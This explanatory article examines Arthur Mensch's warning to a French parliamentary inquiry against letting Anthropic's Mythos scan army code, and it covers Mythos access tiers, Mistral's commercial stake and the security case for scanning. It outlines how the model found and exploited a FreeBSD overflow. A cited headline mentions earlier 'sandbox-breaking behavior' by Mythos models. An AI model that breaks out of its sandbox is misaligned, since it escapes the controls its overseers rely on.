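# Arthur Mensch's warning against scanning French army code with Anthropic's Mythos

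## What Mensch said, and what Mythos is

On 12 May 2026 Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of the French artificial intelligence company Mistral AI, told a parliamentary inquiry in Paris that France could not let Mythos scan its army's code bases. Mythos is a line of AI models known for finding flaws in software. Anthropic, the American company that makes it, restricts who may use it. A code base is all the source code (the instructions that programmers write) for a piece of software, or for all of an organisation's software. Scanning one here means having an AI model read and test the code for flaws that an attacker could use.

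Mensch spent two sentences on the subject, recorded in French in the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). In close translation, he said, "One cannot contemplate the French army's code bases being scanned by Mythos," and gave the reason, "The dependence in this area is so irremediable that solutions must be found." All other versions of the remark are paraphrases that differ from the transcript in ways that affect the argument.

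### The hearing

Mensch gave his warning to a commission of inquiry of the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament. Such a commission is a temporary committee of deputies that takes evidence on one subject and then writes a report. A 1958 ordinance requires witnesses to swear to tell the whole truth. Mensch took the oath, as did Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs and communications, who sat beside him.

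This commission was investigating France's dependence on foreign digital technology and the risks to the country's independence. In the Assemblée nationale transcript of an earlier hearing, the chair described the aim more narrowly, as measuring how exposed public administrations and their data are to technology that non-European companies develop or run. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* records that the commission had heard 112 people in 45 hearings by its closing session. The commission adopted its report on 8 July 2026, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

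Philippe Latombe, the deputy who presided over the inquiry, raised Mythos in one of several questions he put to Mensch at once. He asked what ethical limits Mistral had set itself in defence work, how soon the state needed to invest, and whether Mensch had been able to get access to Mythos and whether it was as powerful as people said. Latombe added that Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had told the inquiry that he had not used the model himself.

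Mensch never said whether he had tried Mythos. He answered the question of its power indirectly, arguing that rival models, including Mistral's, could do the same work. He then brought up army code unprompted. Latombe's question on defence was about ethics, and he had framed it with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. After his two sentences on army code, Mensch moved on to electricity supply, and no deputy returned to army code in the remaining hour or so.

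In the hearing transcript, no one mentions a French or American plan to run Mythos on French army code. Mensch therefore seems to have chosen an extreme example, the code a state would least want a foreign company to examine, to argue for control of the technology.

The oath also matters more for some of what Mensch said that afternoon than for the rest. "One cannot contemplate" is a judgement about policy, and swearing to it doesn't make it any truer. But a few sentences earlier he made a factual claim under oath, that Mistral's models can find every flaw credited to Mythos.

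### How the words changed in retelling

Mensch's second sentence is ambiguous because he used the present tense, saying that dependence in this area *is* irremediable. He could have meant that any country that comes to rely on a foreign supplier for this kind of work cannot get out again. He could equally have meant that France is already in that position. Later in the same answer, he said that American companies supply cloud services to all of European industry and to the French state.

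Taken literally, the sentence also contradicts itself, since nobody can find solutions to something beyond remedy. Mensch used the same adjective, *irrémédiable*, shortly afterwards about American firms buying up Europe's spare electricity, then called for immediate investment because in two years it would be too late. He probably meant something closer to "very hard to undo once it has set in".

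The AI news site The Decoder settled on one of these readings. Its article *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* reports his argument as being that a scan "would create a dependency that's nearly impossible to reverse". "Nearly impossible" is a fair softening of *irrémédiable*, but "would create" changes more, because it makes the scan the cause of the dependence. If that is right, France can avoid the dependence by refusing the scan. If the dependence already exists, refusing won't remove it, and the "solutions" have to include something more, such as a French or European tool that does the same job. The word "letting" in the headline also suggests that somebody was about to allow the scan. The Decoder gives YouTube as its source, so its writer may have worked from the video, and parliamentary transcripts do tidy up speech. Still,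 the official wording leaves open whether the scan would cause the dependence.

The deputy Patricia Lemoine changed Mensch's warning more. Her question to the economy minister, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, published on 23 June 2026, asked what position France was taking in talks about giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In support, she cited Mensch as having told parliament that the army's *databases* cannot be scanned by a model "whose chain one does not control".

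Lemoine's question replaces *bases de code* (code bases) with *bases de données* (databases). A database holds records, such as personnel files or stock lists, while a code base holds the instructions that make software run. A foreign company shown a database could read the records, but one shown a code base could learn where the software is weak, which is the danger Mythos raises. Lemoine's mistake fits the rest of her question, which dwells on leaks of citizens' personal data.

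She added the clause about the chain. Mensch did say in the same answer, while discussing drones and deterrence, that France has to master AI from end to end, but he did not give that as the reason for keeping Mythos away from army code. Her clause also extends his remark from Mythos to any model whose making France does not control. Lemoine and The Decoder did not mention a plan to scan army code either.

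### Vulnerabilities, exploits and a scan in practice

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. The difference matters for Mythos, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the first version of the model, gives an example of it.

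FreeBSD is an operating system used on servers and other machines. Its file-sharing service copied part of each incoming request into a 96-byte space, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A stranger could therefore write as many as 304 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever the machine kept there. This vulnerability had been in the code for 17 years. Mythos Preview found it and worked out an exploit, with no human help after the first instruction. The exploit sends six requests in a row, and their overflowing bytes make the server add the attacker's key to the list of those who may log in with full control.

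Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. It is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic had not trained specifically for this task, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to broader gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided.

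To run a scan, the researchers say, they put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and ask the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines some constants gets a 1, and one that takes in raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, repeating this as often as it needs. It then either reports that it found no flaw or writes a report with steps for reproducing the flaw and a demonstration exploit. A final copy checks whether the reported flaw is real and serious enough to matter.

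A thorough scan of an army's software would produce a list of ways to break into it, some with working demonstrations. The army's engineers would need the same list to fix the vulnerabilities.

Source code makes flaws easier to find, but Mythos Preview can also find them without it. Carlini and colleagues gave the model finished programs whose source is secret. It reconstructed plausible source code, searched that for flaws, and checked its findings against the original programs. They found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way.

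### Who can use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced a programme of the same name that gives selected organisations the model to secure their own software and the open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to start fixing such flaws before attackers had comparable models.

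The eleven outside partners named at the launch were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Partners use the model through Anthropic's service or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They send it their code and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the model. Anthropic also disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US government officials, which would probably concern a French deputy worried about sovereignty.

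When Mensch testified, there was one version of Mythos, and about 50 organisations had access to it. On 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 more, based in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Lemoine's figure of about forty hand-picked and almost exclusively American users was therefore out of date by the time the question appeared in print.

Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview several times, and what holds for one version need not hold for the next. The versions up to December 2026 are these:

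- Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026, for members of Project Glasswing.
- Mythos 5, 9 June 2026, the release date in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It went to Glasswing members as an upgrade, at less than half the price. The US government had access to it suspended that same month, and Anthropic later restored it.
- Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026, for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic at first limited it to a set of US organisations.
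- Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026, again for vetted organisations, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported.

Since Mythos 5, each version has had a public counterpart called Fable, which uses the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems watch for risky requests, including requests for help with hacking, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifts some of these restrictions in Mythos for users it trusts, so the name Mythos now refers to a level of access as much as to the technology.

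Since 6 October 2026, security teams have applied for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Glasswing members are moving into the tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directs teams that want Mythos 5.2 to the same programme.

Businesses can also use Mythos without this kind of vetting. In August Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security, a scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer picks a code base it owns. Mythos scans it and returns each flaw with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested repair, which a human has to approve. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, so it cannot ask for an exploit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives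 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) confirms that the product now offers Mythos 5.2 to customers outside the verification programme. An organisation that wanted Mythos to scan its code needed a place in Project Glasswing in May, but by November it needed only a Claude Enterprise subscription.

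## Mensch's argument and his company's stake in it

Mensch's two sentences about army code depend on claims he made elsewhere in the 90-minute hearing. Put together, they make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Defending the country against cyberattack is a core function of the state.
2. A state has to control the tools it uses for its core functions.
3. A foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, can refuse France access to AI it imports.
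4. Dependence on a foreign tool for this kind of work is very hard to undo.
5. Comparable models exist outside the United States.
6. So France must use tools it controls, and must not have Mythos scan the army's code.

Mensch presented the argument in a different order, but every step corresponds to something in the Assemblée nationale transcript. He supported some steps much better than others.

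Mensch asserted in half a sentence that cyberdefence is *régalien*, the French word for core functions that belong to the sovereign state, such as the army, the police and the courts. No deputy objected, and few people would dispute the claim.

He gave more support for his claim about control. He said armies already use AI in their operations centres to make battlefield decisions and gather intelligence, so a country without the technology has to import it, and the seller may refuse. His demand that France master AI from end to end goes further, and it conflicts with his opening statement, where he asked whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on non-European suppliers and answered "obviously not". By his own account, then, France can't control every link from the chip to the finished product. He must mean something weaker by control, probably that no outsider should be able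 to switch the tool off or dictate its use.

Mensch told the deputies that the danger of being refused access was not theoretical and that "we have seen it in various places", but he did not name any. A month later, Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos. Mensch called this "a validation" of Mistral's warnings to its customers in an interview with Nolan for *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (2026).

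Mensch offered no direct support for the claim that dependence is so hard to undo. His closest argument in the hearing was about cloud services. He estimated that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the giant cloud companies, and he explained that suppliers spend heavily at first because they can raise prices once they have captured the market. That describes how customers get stuck with a service they rely on every day, but a scan isn't obviously that kind of service. An army could commission one, repair the flaws it found, and not come back. It might come to need the scanner constantly, since programmers keep changing code, but Mensch didn't make that case.

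He gave no test results for his claim that other companies' models, including Mistral's, can do what Mythos does.

The first three premises justify building a French scanner, but they don't justify barring the army from using Mythos until that scanner is ready. If access stopped halfway, the army would lose the tool but keep the repairs it had already made. A scan becomes something France "cannot contemplate" only if dependence sets in quickly and lasts. And the army would lose little from a ban only if another scanner is about as good. Mensch's conclusion depends most on these two premises, for which he gave the least evidence.

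Mensch's only criticism of a competitor was that an unnamed American one was very good at "the marketing of fear". He did not accuse Anthropic of stealing code or predict that the army's code would leak. His colleague Herblin-Stoop came closer to the question of secrecy when she said that a sovereign cloud service must keep data out of reach of American jurisdiction. She cited the Cloud Act, a US law that covers data American companies hold abroad. Mensch agreed that this was an issue, then immediately raised another, saying that when foreign companies control European firms, the revenue goes back to headquarters and pays for research there.

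### Bargaining power, electricity and public orders

As in that answer, Mensch treated dependence as an economic problem for most of the hearing. He asked the deputies to stop thinking of sovereignty as isolationism and to consider, as people in business do, what leverage they have. He argued that Europe has none if it imports all its digital services from the United States, but that making some of its own and exporting a few would give it something to bargain with, just as exports of goods help the European Union in trade talks.

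This is a more moderate position than his remark about army code. A state that wants bargaining power can still use American products, as long as it has a substitute good enough to make losing them tolerable. By that reasoning, France could let Mythos scan some army software if a French scanner were ready to take over. Mensch evidently thinks army code is an exception, presumably because defence is a core state function, but he never said why bargaining power would not be enough there.

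The two-year deadline Mensch gave the deputies concerns spare electricity, not cybersecurity. France has an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, which data centres can use to provide AI services. Mensch expects the richest companies to take that surplus within two years. Others would then have to wait for new power stations. By his figures, 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion over five years, so using the whole surplus would cost around $450 billion. Mistral's own target, which he admitted was not enough, is 1 gigawatt by 2029, about a ninth of the surplus and possibly a year after the deadline. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026) recast the deadline as the time Europe has left to stop losing the AI race as a whole, which is close to the impression Mensch wanted to give the deputies. He ended by warning that France would otherwise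 become "a vassal state".

His remedy was public procurement. He estimated that public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's economy, and he wanted governments to concentrate it on AI suppliers instead of subsidising users of digital services. A company with long-term orders can borrow against them and build data centres before its competitors do. He said the Americans have used public demand this way since the 1940s.

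Mensch did not believe regulation would offer protection. He argued that rules raise costs that only big companies can bear, and that big American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels. Herblin-Stoop nonetheless supported one kind of rule, a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing, which she called an imperfect way to create opportunities for European companies.

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told parliament that the way out of dependence was for governments to buy more AI from European companies. Only a handful of European companies build advanced models, and Nolan describes Mistral as the front-runner.

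### What Mistral sells to the state

The chair opened the hearing by asking the witnesses to declare any interest that might influence their testimony. The transcript records no separate declaration from Mensch, though he listed several public bodies among Mistral's customers in his opening statement and later mentioned the company's work for the armed forces ministry.

That work falls under a framework agreement, a contract that sets the terms on which many bodies can place orders. The ministry signed it on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). It makes Mistral's models, software and services available to all the armed forces, the ministry's departments, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the aerospace research office ONERA. Mistral said that its products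 would run on French infrastructure and that it would adapt its models using the forces' data. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* (2026) gives the term as three years and the value as undisclosed.

AMIAD, the ministry's agency for AI in defence, runs the agreement. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with the agency's technical deputy director, lists practical uses that include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon. *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) adds joint research on robotics, automation, systems embedded in equipment, and models that handle more than text. None of these uses is a security scan of the army's software.

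Mistral is also one of several companies, including Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, developing Arcadia, an AI system that helps commanders run a battle. Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, calling Arcadia "our response to Maven", the system that the American company Palantir supplies to NATO. France hopes to interest its European partners in Arcadia, but La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported in October that the project had failed to win European funding because it was, for now, too French.

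Defence brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, from the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces among others, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence customers* (2026). Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which would make defence worth €100 million to €150 million. Speaking from memory at the hearing, Mensch said that public customers provided 20% of software revenue and French public customers 10%. The French state is therefore a valuable customer, but Mistral would survive without it. The public-sector figures presumably include military customers, so adding them to the defence share would count some revenue twice.

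More awkwardly, Mensch's company was preparing a product for the same market when he warned parliament against the American scanner. On 28 May, 16 days after the hearing, he confirmed to AFP that Mistral was working on a cybersecurity product for companies and would offer it "this year". He had already told the deputies that Mistral was helping customers with software vulnerabilities. AFP pointed out that big European banks had no access to Mythos at that time, which made them obvious buyers for Mistral's product. The warning was therefore useful advertising, whether or not the army ever bought anything.

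Mensch's commercial stake doesn't make him wrong. The US government can withhold an American model, and it has done so. People with different incentives have also made similar points. Justel asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported that the chief of the French defence staff said France could not leave the mastery of data to either China or the United States. Both men speak for the buyer, which suffers if the French tool turns out to be worse, but they aren't neutral either, since their ministry has publicly committed itself to Mistral. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea that Mythos finds flaws other models miss.

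Mensch's conflict of interest matters most for the claims that rest only on his word. He claimed that dependence is nearly irreversible and that Mistral's models can match Mythos. The conflict matters most for the second claim, because his company would profit if customers believed it. It matters much less for the view that states should control their military tools. He also made at least one admission that hurt his case, that Europe cannot do without foreign suppliers. His complaint that Mistral's computing target was too small was also a request for bigger orders, so it is less clearly a second one.

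### How independent Mistral is

A French scanner would benefit France less if its maker, like Mythos, depended on the United States. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy writing the commission's report, ended her questions by asking Mensch whether the Americans could buy Mistral. He replied that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the company, and that he would have been delighted to have European ones as investors but there weren't any. He added that Mistral turns down takeover offers and intends to list on a stock exchange eventually.

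French Tech Journal reported this as *foreign* capital being below 30%, which is a different claim. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is foreign but is not a venture capital firm, and it bought 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA* puts the three founders' stake at about 35.5%, that of French shareholders as a whole at 62.6% and that of the American fund Andreessen Horowitz at about 7%. Those percentages seem to predate the latest funding rounds, so they probably overstate the French share.

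Mistral's ownership changed again in September 2026, when the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. At that price, the investors in the round bought just under a seventh of the company. Samsung of South Korea led the round, with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. The new shareholders included funds managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, whose army is a Mistral customer. Several American investors put in more money, including Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mistral has not disclosed the resulting shareholdings, so outsiders can't tell whether "less than 30%" was still accurate in December.

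Holding shares does not necessarily give investors control, though. Clubic reports that the founders still run the company, and that ASML's finance director sits on its strategic committee without a veto. The French state can also review foreign investments in strategic sectors. Clubic argues, convincingly, that this power works better against a sudden takeover than against gradual dilution, where each funding round looks harmless.

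Mistral's dependence on American technology is clearer. Its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, outside Paris, is designed around 13,800 Nvidia chips. Seven banks, including France's BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole CIB, lent $830 million for it. Clubic also says that Mistral trains its models on Microsoft's servers under a 2024 partnership. Mensch told the inquiry under oath that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France, on the country's largest computing cluster. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different models. Nolan wrote in August that Mistral still relied to some extent on American chips and cloud services, and that it had recently expanded the Microsoft partnership. In September, Mensch said that the company would keep renting computing power while it built more of its own, and that it planned to rely entirely on its own in the long term, according to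 Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*.

Foreign money will fund some of that capacity. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, asked Mensch about Campus IA, a huge data centre project south-east of Paris that borders his constituency. Saint-Martin said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, was putting 35 billion into it and that Nvidia was a partner. Mensch described Mistral's stake as tiny but confirmed that part of the site would supply Mistral and another part would serve the giant cloud companies. He said France has no pension funds able to invest on that scale, so it has to take foreign capital and make sure that control and governance are sound.

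### What a French supplier would change

Mensch told Saint-Martin to think of sovereignty as a path. That is a sensible way to compare Mistral with Mythos, since neither would make the French army independent.

The biggest difference is where the model runs. Mistral will host a model for a customer or, for a licence fee, install it on the customer's own machines. Anthropic doesn't offer the second option for Mythos. An army that chose the installed version could scan its code without sending it anywhere, and no foreign government could turn the model off remotely.

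The armed forces already work roughly this way. LeMagIT reports that they can use non-European software but generally keep it to non-sensitive tasks and install it in their own fortified data centres. A Mythos scan of sensitive army code would breach both conditions. The ministry's usual practice therefore already largely rules out what Mensch told parliament was unthinkable.

Mistral also gives up any say over how the ministry uses its products. Mensch told the inquiry that a company lacks the democratic legitimacy to set limits for an army. Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An army may reasonably see a supplier's rules as another form of dependence, though such rules would hardly hinder it in checking its own software for flaws.

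But the army could get most of the protection against a cut-off without buying French, by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download such a model, because the developer has published its trained parameters, and it doesn't matter where the developer is based. The ministry has done this since December 2024 with GenIAl, an in-house assistant that runs open-weight models on military infrastructure and had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Mensch made the same point about Chinese models in September, saying that running them on Mistral's own infrastructure creates little dependence because the data stays there, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. He had reservations about the long run, since nobody knows when Chinese developers will release their next models or whether Beijing will restrict exports.

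Mistral's advantage over a downloaded foreign model should therefore be continuity. It can adapt its models to the army's data and promise a better one next year. Mensch told Mint that customers want this promise and that Mistral can keep it only by continuing to train its own models. That promise matters a lot for a scanner. A model on the army's machines would still work if relations with Washington collapsed, but attackers would keep getting better models.

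Mistral still needs American chips and investors' money to train new models. If the United States stopped selling Nvidia chips to France, the chips already in French data centres would keep running, so the army would have months or years to react, whereas a Mythos user might have had no time at all. But Mistral would struggle to build the larger clusters it needs for new models. Nolan judged in August that its models already could not compete with the best American systems, or even with some Chinese ones. A contract with Mistral would therefore protect the army well against suddenly losing its scanner, but much less well against attackers with a better one.

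## The case for scanning sensitive code with the strongest model available

If the French army refuses to let Mythos read its code, the flaws Mythos would have found will remain until someone repairs them, and an attacker may find them first. Refusing the best scanner therefore carries its own security risk, which Mensch left out of his argument.

The army could reduce that risk by scanning its code with a French model, or a downloaded one, and repairing whatever turned up. This would leave the flaws that only a better model can find, and an enemy with such a model would find them too. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Showing the code to an American company is a risk, but the army already takes a risk by leaving it unscanned.

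### How quickly attackers move

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the inquiry twelve days before Mensch appeared that the number of vulnerabilities made public had grown by an average of 18% a year over five years, to 50,000 a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He said attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication, far too fast for anyone to repair them first.

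Taken literally, that would mean attackers exploit nearly 17,000 flaws a year on their first day, which is hard to believe. Strubel probably meant a third of the flaws that attackers end up using, which is a much smaller group. Even so, a defender who waits for publication is too late for that third, and can only get ahead of attackers by finding the flaws first.

The number of published vulnerabilities has also exceeded his figure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports that 93,450 had been published in 2026 by early November.

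Two parties are also now more likely to find the same flaw. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it privately tells the maintainers and publishes the details later. From January 2027, it will generally publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck noticed that duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. Bookkeeping probably accounts for some of that increase, but it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation.

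Attackers also use AI tools. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

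The British agency also said that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An ordinary company therefore has reason to install updates promptly before worrying about Mythos. The agency's finding should be less reassuring to an army. General Emmanuel Naëgelen, who commands the French armed forces' cyberdefence, told deputies in June that the attacks on his ministry's secrets are very sophisticated and generally the work of foreign intelligence services, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2026).

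### What Mozilla did with Firefox

The best-documented result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers built on their existing system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. They added a harness, software that gives a model its instructions and tools and collects the results. The scan then ran much like Anthropic's own, with each copy of the model searching one file and building test cases to trigger the bugs it suspected. Running the test cases filtered out speculative bug reports, which had made Mozilla's experiments with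 older models impractical. The engineers then removed duplicates, judged how urgent each bug was, and wrote and tested the fixes.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 needed unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor. The sample of bug reports Mozilla published from its AI scanning includes a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one.

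The 271 bugs don't each give an attacker a way into Firefox. Mozilla rates bugs by how the program crashes and generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use them. The browser also has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. In the logs, the models repeatedly tried one route that outside researchers had used before, and failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

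Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, including those found by other means, which was more than in all of 2025. Over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla had also improved its harness since the earlier scan, so the jump from 22 to 271 wasn't due only to the better model. Still, Mozilla uses the model rather than selling it, and it counted repairs as well as findings. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

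### More flaws than people can fix

Results from the rest of Project Glasswing are harder to judge. In May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software within a month, but it gave no total for repairs. Until May, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, as Quartz (2026) reported, which left outsiders little to check.

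The internet company Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic said Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false positives better than that of human testers. But Cloudflare itself warned of many false positives, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, particularly in C and C++ code, where programmers must manage memory safely themselves.

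Anthropic publishes more about the open-source software it scans itself, and those figures show that checking and repairing flaws lags behind finding them. On its dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from all its Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has yet checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 repairs, about one for every eight findings reported.

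Even that may be an overestimate, since VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger on the same site. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and he called the data fishy (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Timing explains part of the gap, because more than half the ledger's entries appeared after early September and their maintainers have had little time to fix them. But VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes over those eight weeks, so few of the older flaws were being fixed either.

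Maintainers also dispute whether some of the scanner's findings are flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

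According to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That number alone doesn't show whether the flaws were never much use to attackers or whether defenders fixed them in time, which is the purpose of scanning.

An army scanning its own code would be more like Mozilla than like an unpaid maintainer, because it could order its own engineers to start fixing the flaws. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had used Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. But Naëgelen told deputies that France is short of cybersecurity specialists and that the armed forces struggle to keep young engineers, who can earn more elsewhere. If the army can repair only 100 flaws this year, a scanner that finds 1,000 helps mainly by showing which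 100 to fix first. A stronger model might still be worth using for that, since Mozilla found that upgrades also improved the test cases and the explanations of each bug's impact.

### French companies asking for access

Some large French companies want Mythos despite the dependence it could bring. Olivier Biton, who runs technological transformation at Crédit Agricole, told L'Usine digitale that the bank was working with Anthropic, particularly on cybersecurity, and wanted to join the organisations with access. Clubic reported his comments alongside a Le Monde story that the telecoms company Orange was also in talks. Other French companies had approached Anthropic but did not want to be named. No EU company had been able to join Glasswing at that point, although ENISA had access.

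Crédit Agricole's investment bank helped to finance Mistral's data centre, so the group is unlikely to be hostile to French AI. It apparently sees no contradiction in also seeking access to Mythos. Clubic gives no specific reason for Orange's interest, but one obvious reason is that an attack on the telecoms operator's network would also affect its customers.

*Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026), a paper from the French cybersecurity industry's shared hub, Campus Cyber, predicts that AI will expose a wave of old flaws in widely used software, banking systems and industrial equipment. Its contributors, who include heads of IT and security, argue that users who want security above all else will have to buy American AI, because no European model performs comparably in cybersecurity. The paper warns that those who refuse in the name of independence would face AI "à mains nues" (with their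 bare hands) and take an operational risk that would be hard to justify.

Yet the same paper advises security chiefs to use European or open-source AI, always under human supervision. It also compares the country's cyber defences to its nuclear deterrent, which France would never let depend on outsiders. To resolve the conflict, Campus Cyber proposes that Europe build its own capable models, with more computing power for Mistral and an independent European test bench. Until those exist, a company that follows the advice to buy European will have a weaker defence, by the paper's own account.

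### How far the case carries over to army code

Naëgelen made the military version of the argument, though he did not mention Mythos. He said AI can improve the security of the code in weapons and command systems. He thought the important thing was to have capable models and enough computing power, and said AMIAD, the ministry's own AI agency, was helping with that.

The armed forces are preparing for a possible major war within three to four years, and he expects massive cyberattacks to come first. In such a war, he said, attackers would try to stop the army from using its command systems and weapons at the most critical moment. An enemy planning that would keep a useful flaw secret for years, so the absence of attacks today is weak evidence that the code is safe.

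The case is weaker for secret code, though. Anyone can scan Firefox, so several people may find the same flaw, but a hostile intelligence service would have to steal a missile's source code before scanning it. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because Mythos Preview can find flaws in finished programs without their source code, and other states can capture or buy the weapons. General Patrick Touak, who heads the interior ministry's cyber command, told the same hearing that spies break into the systems of defence companies' subcontractors. Secrecy therefore delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how widely the software has spread.

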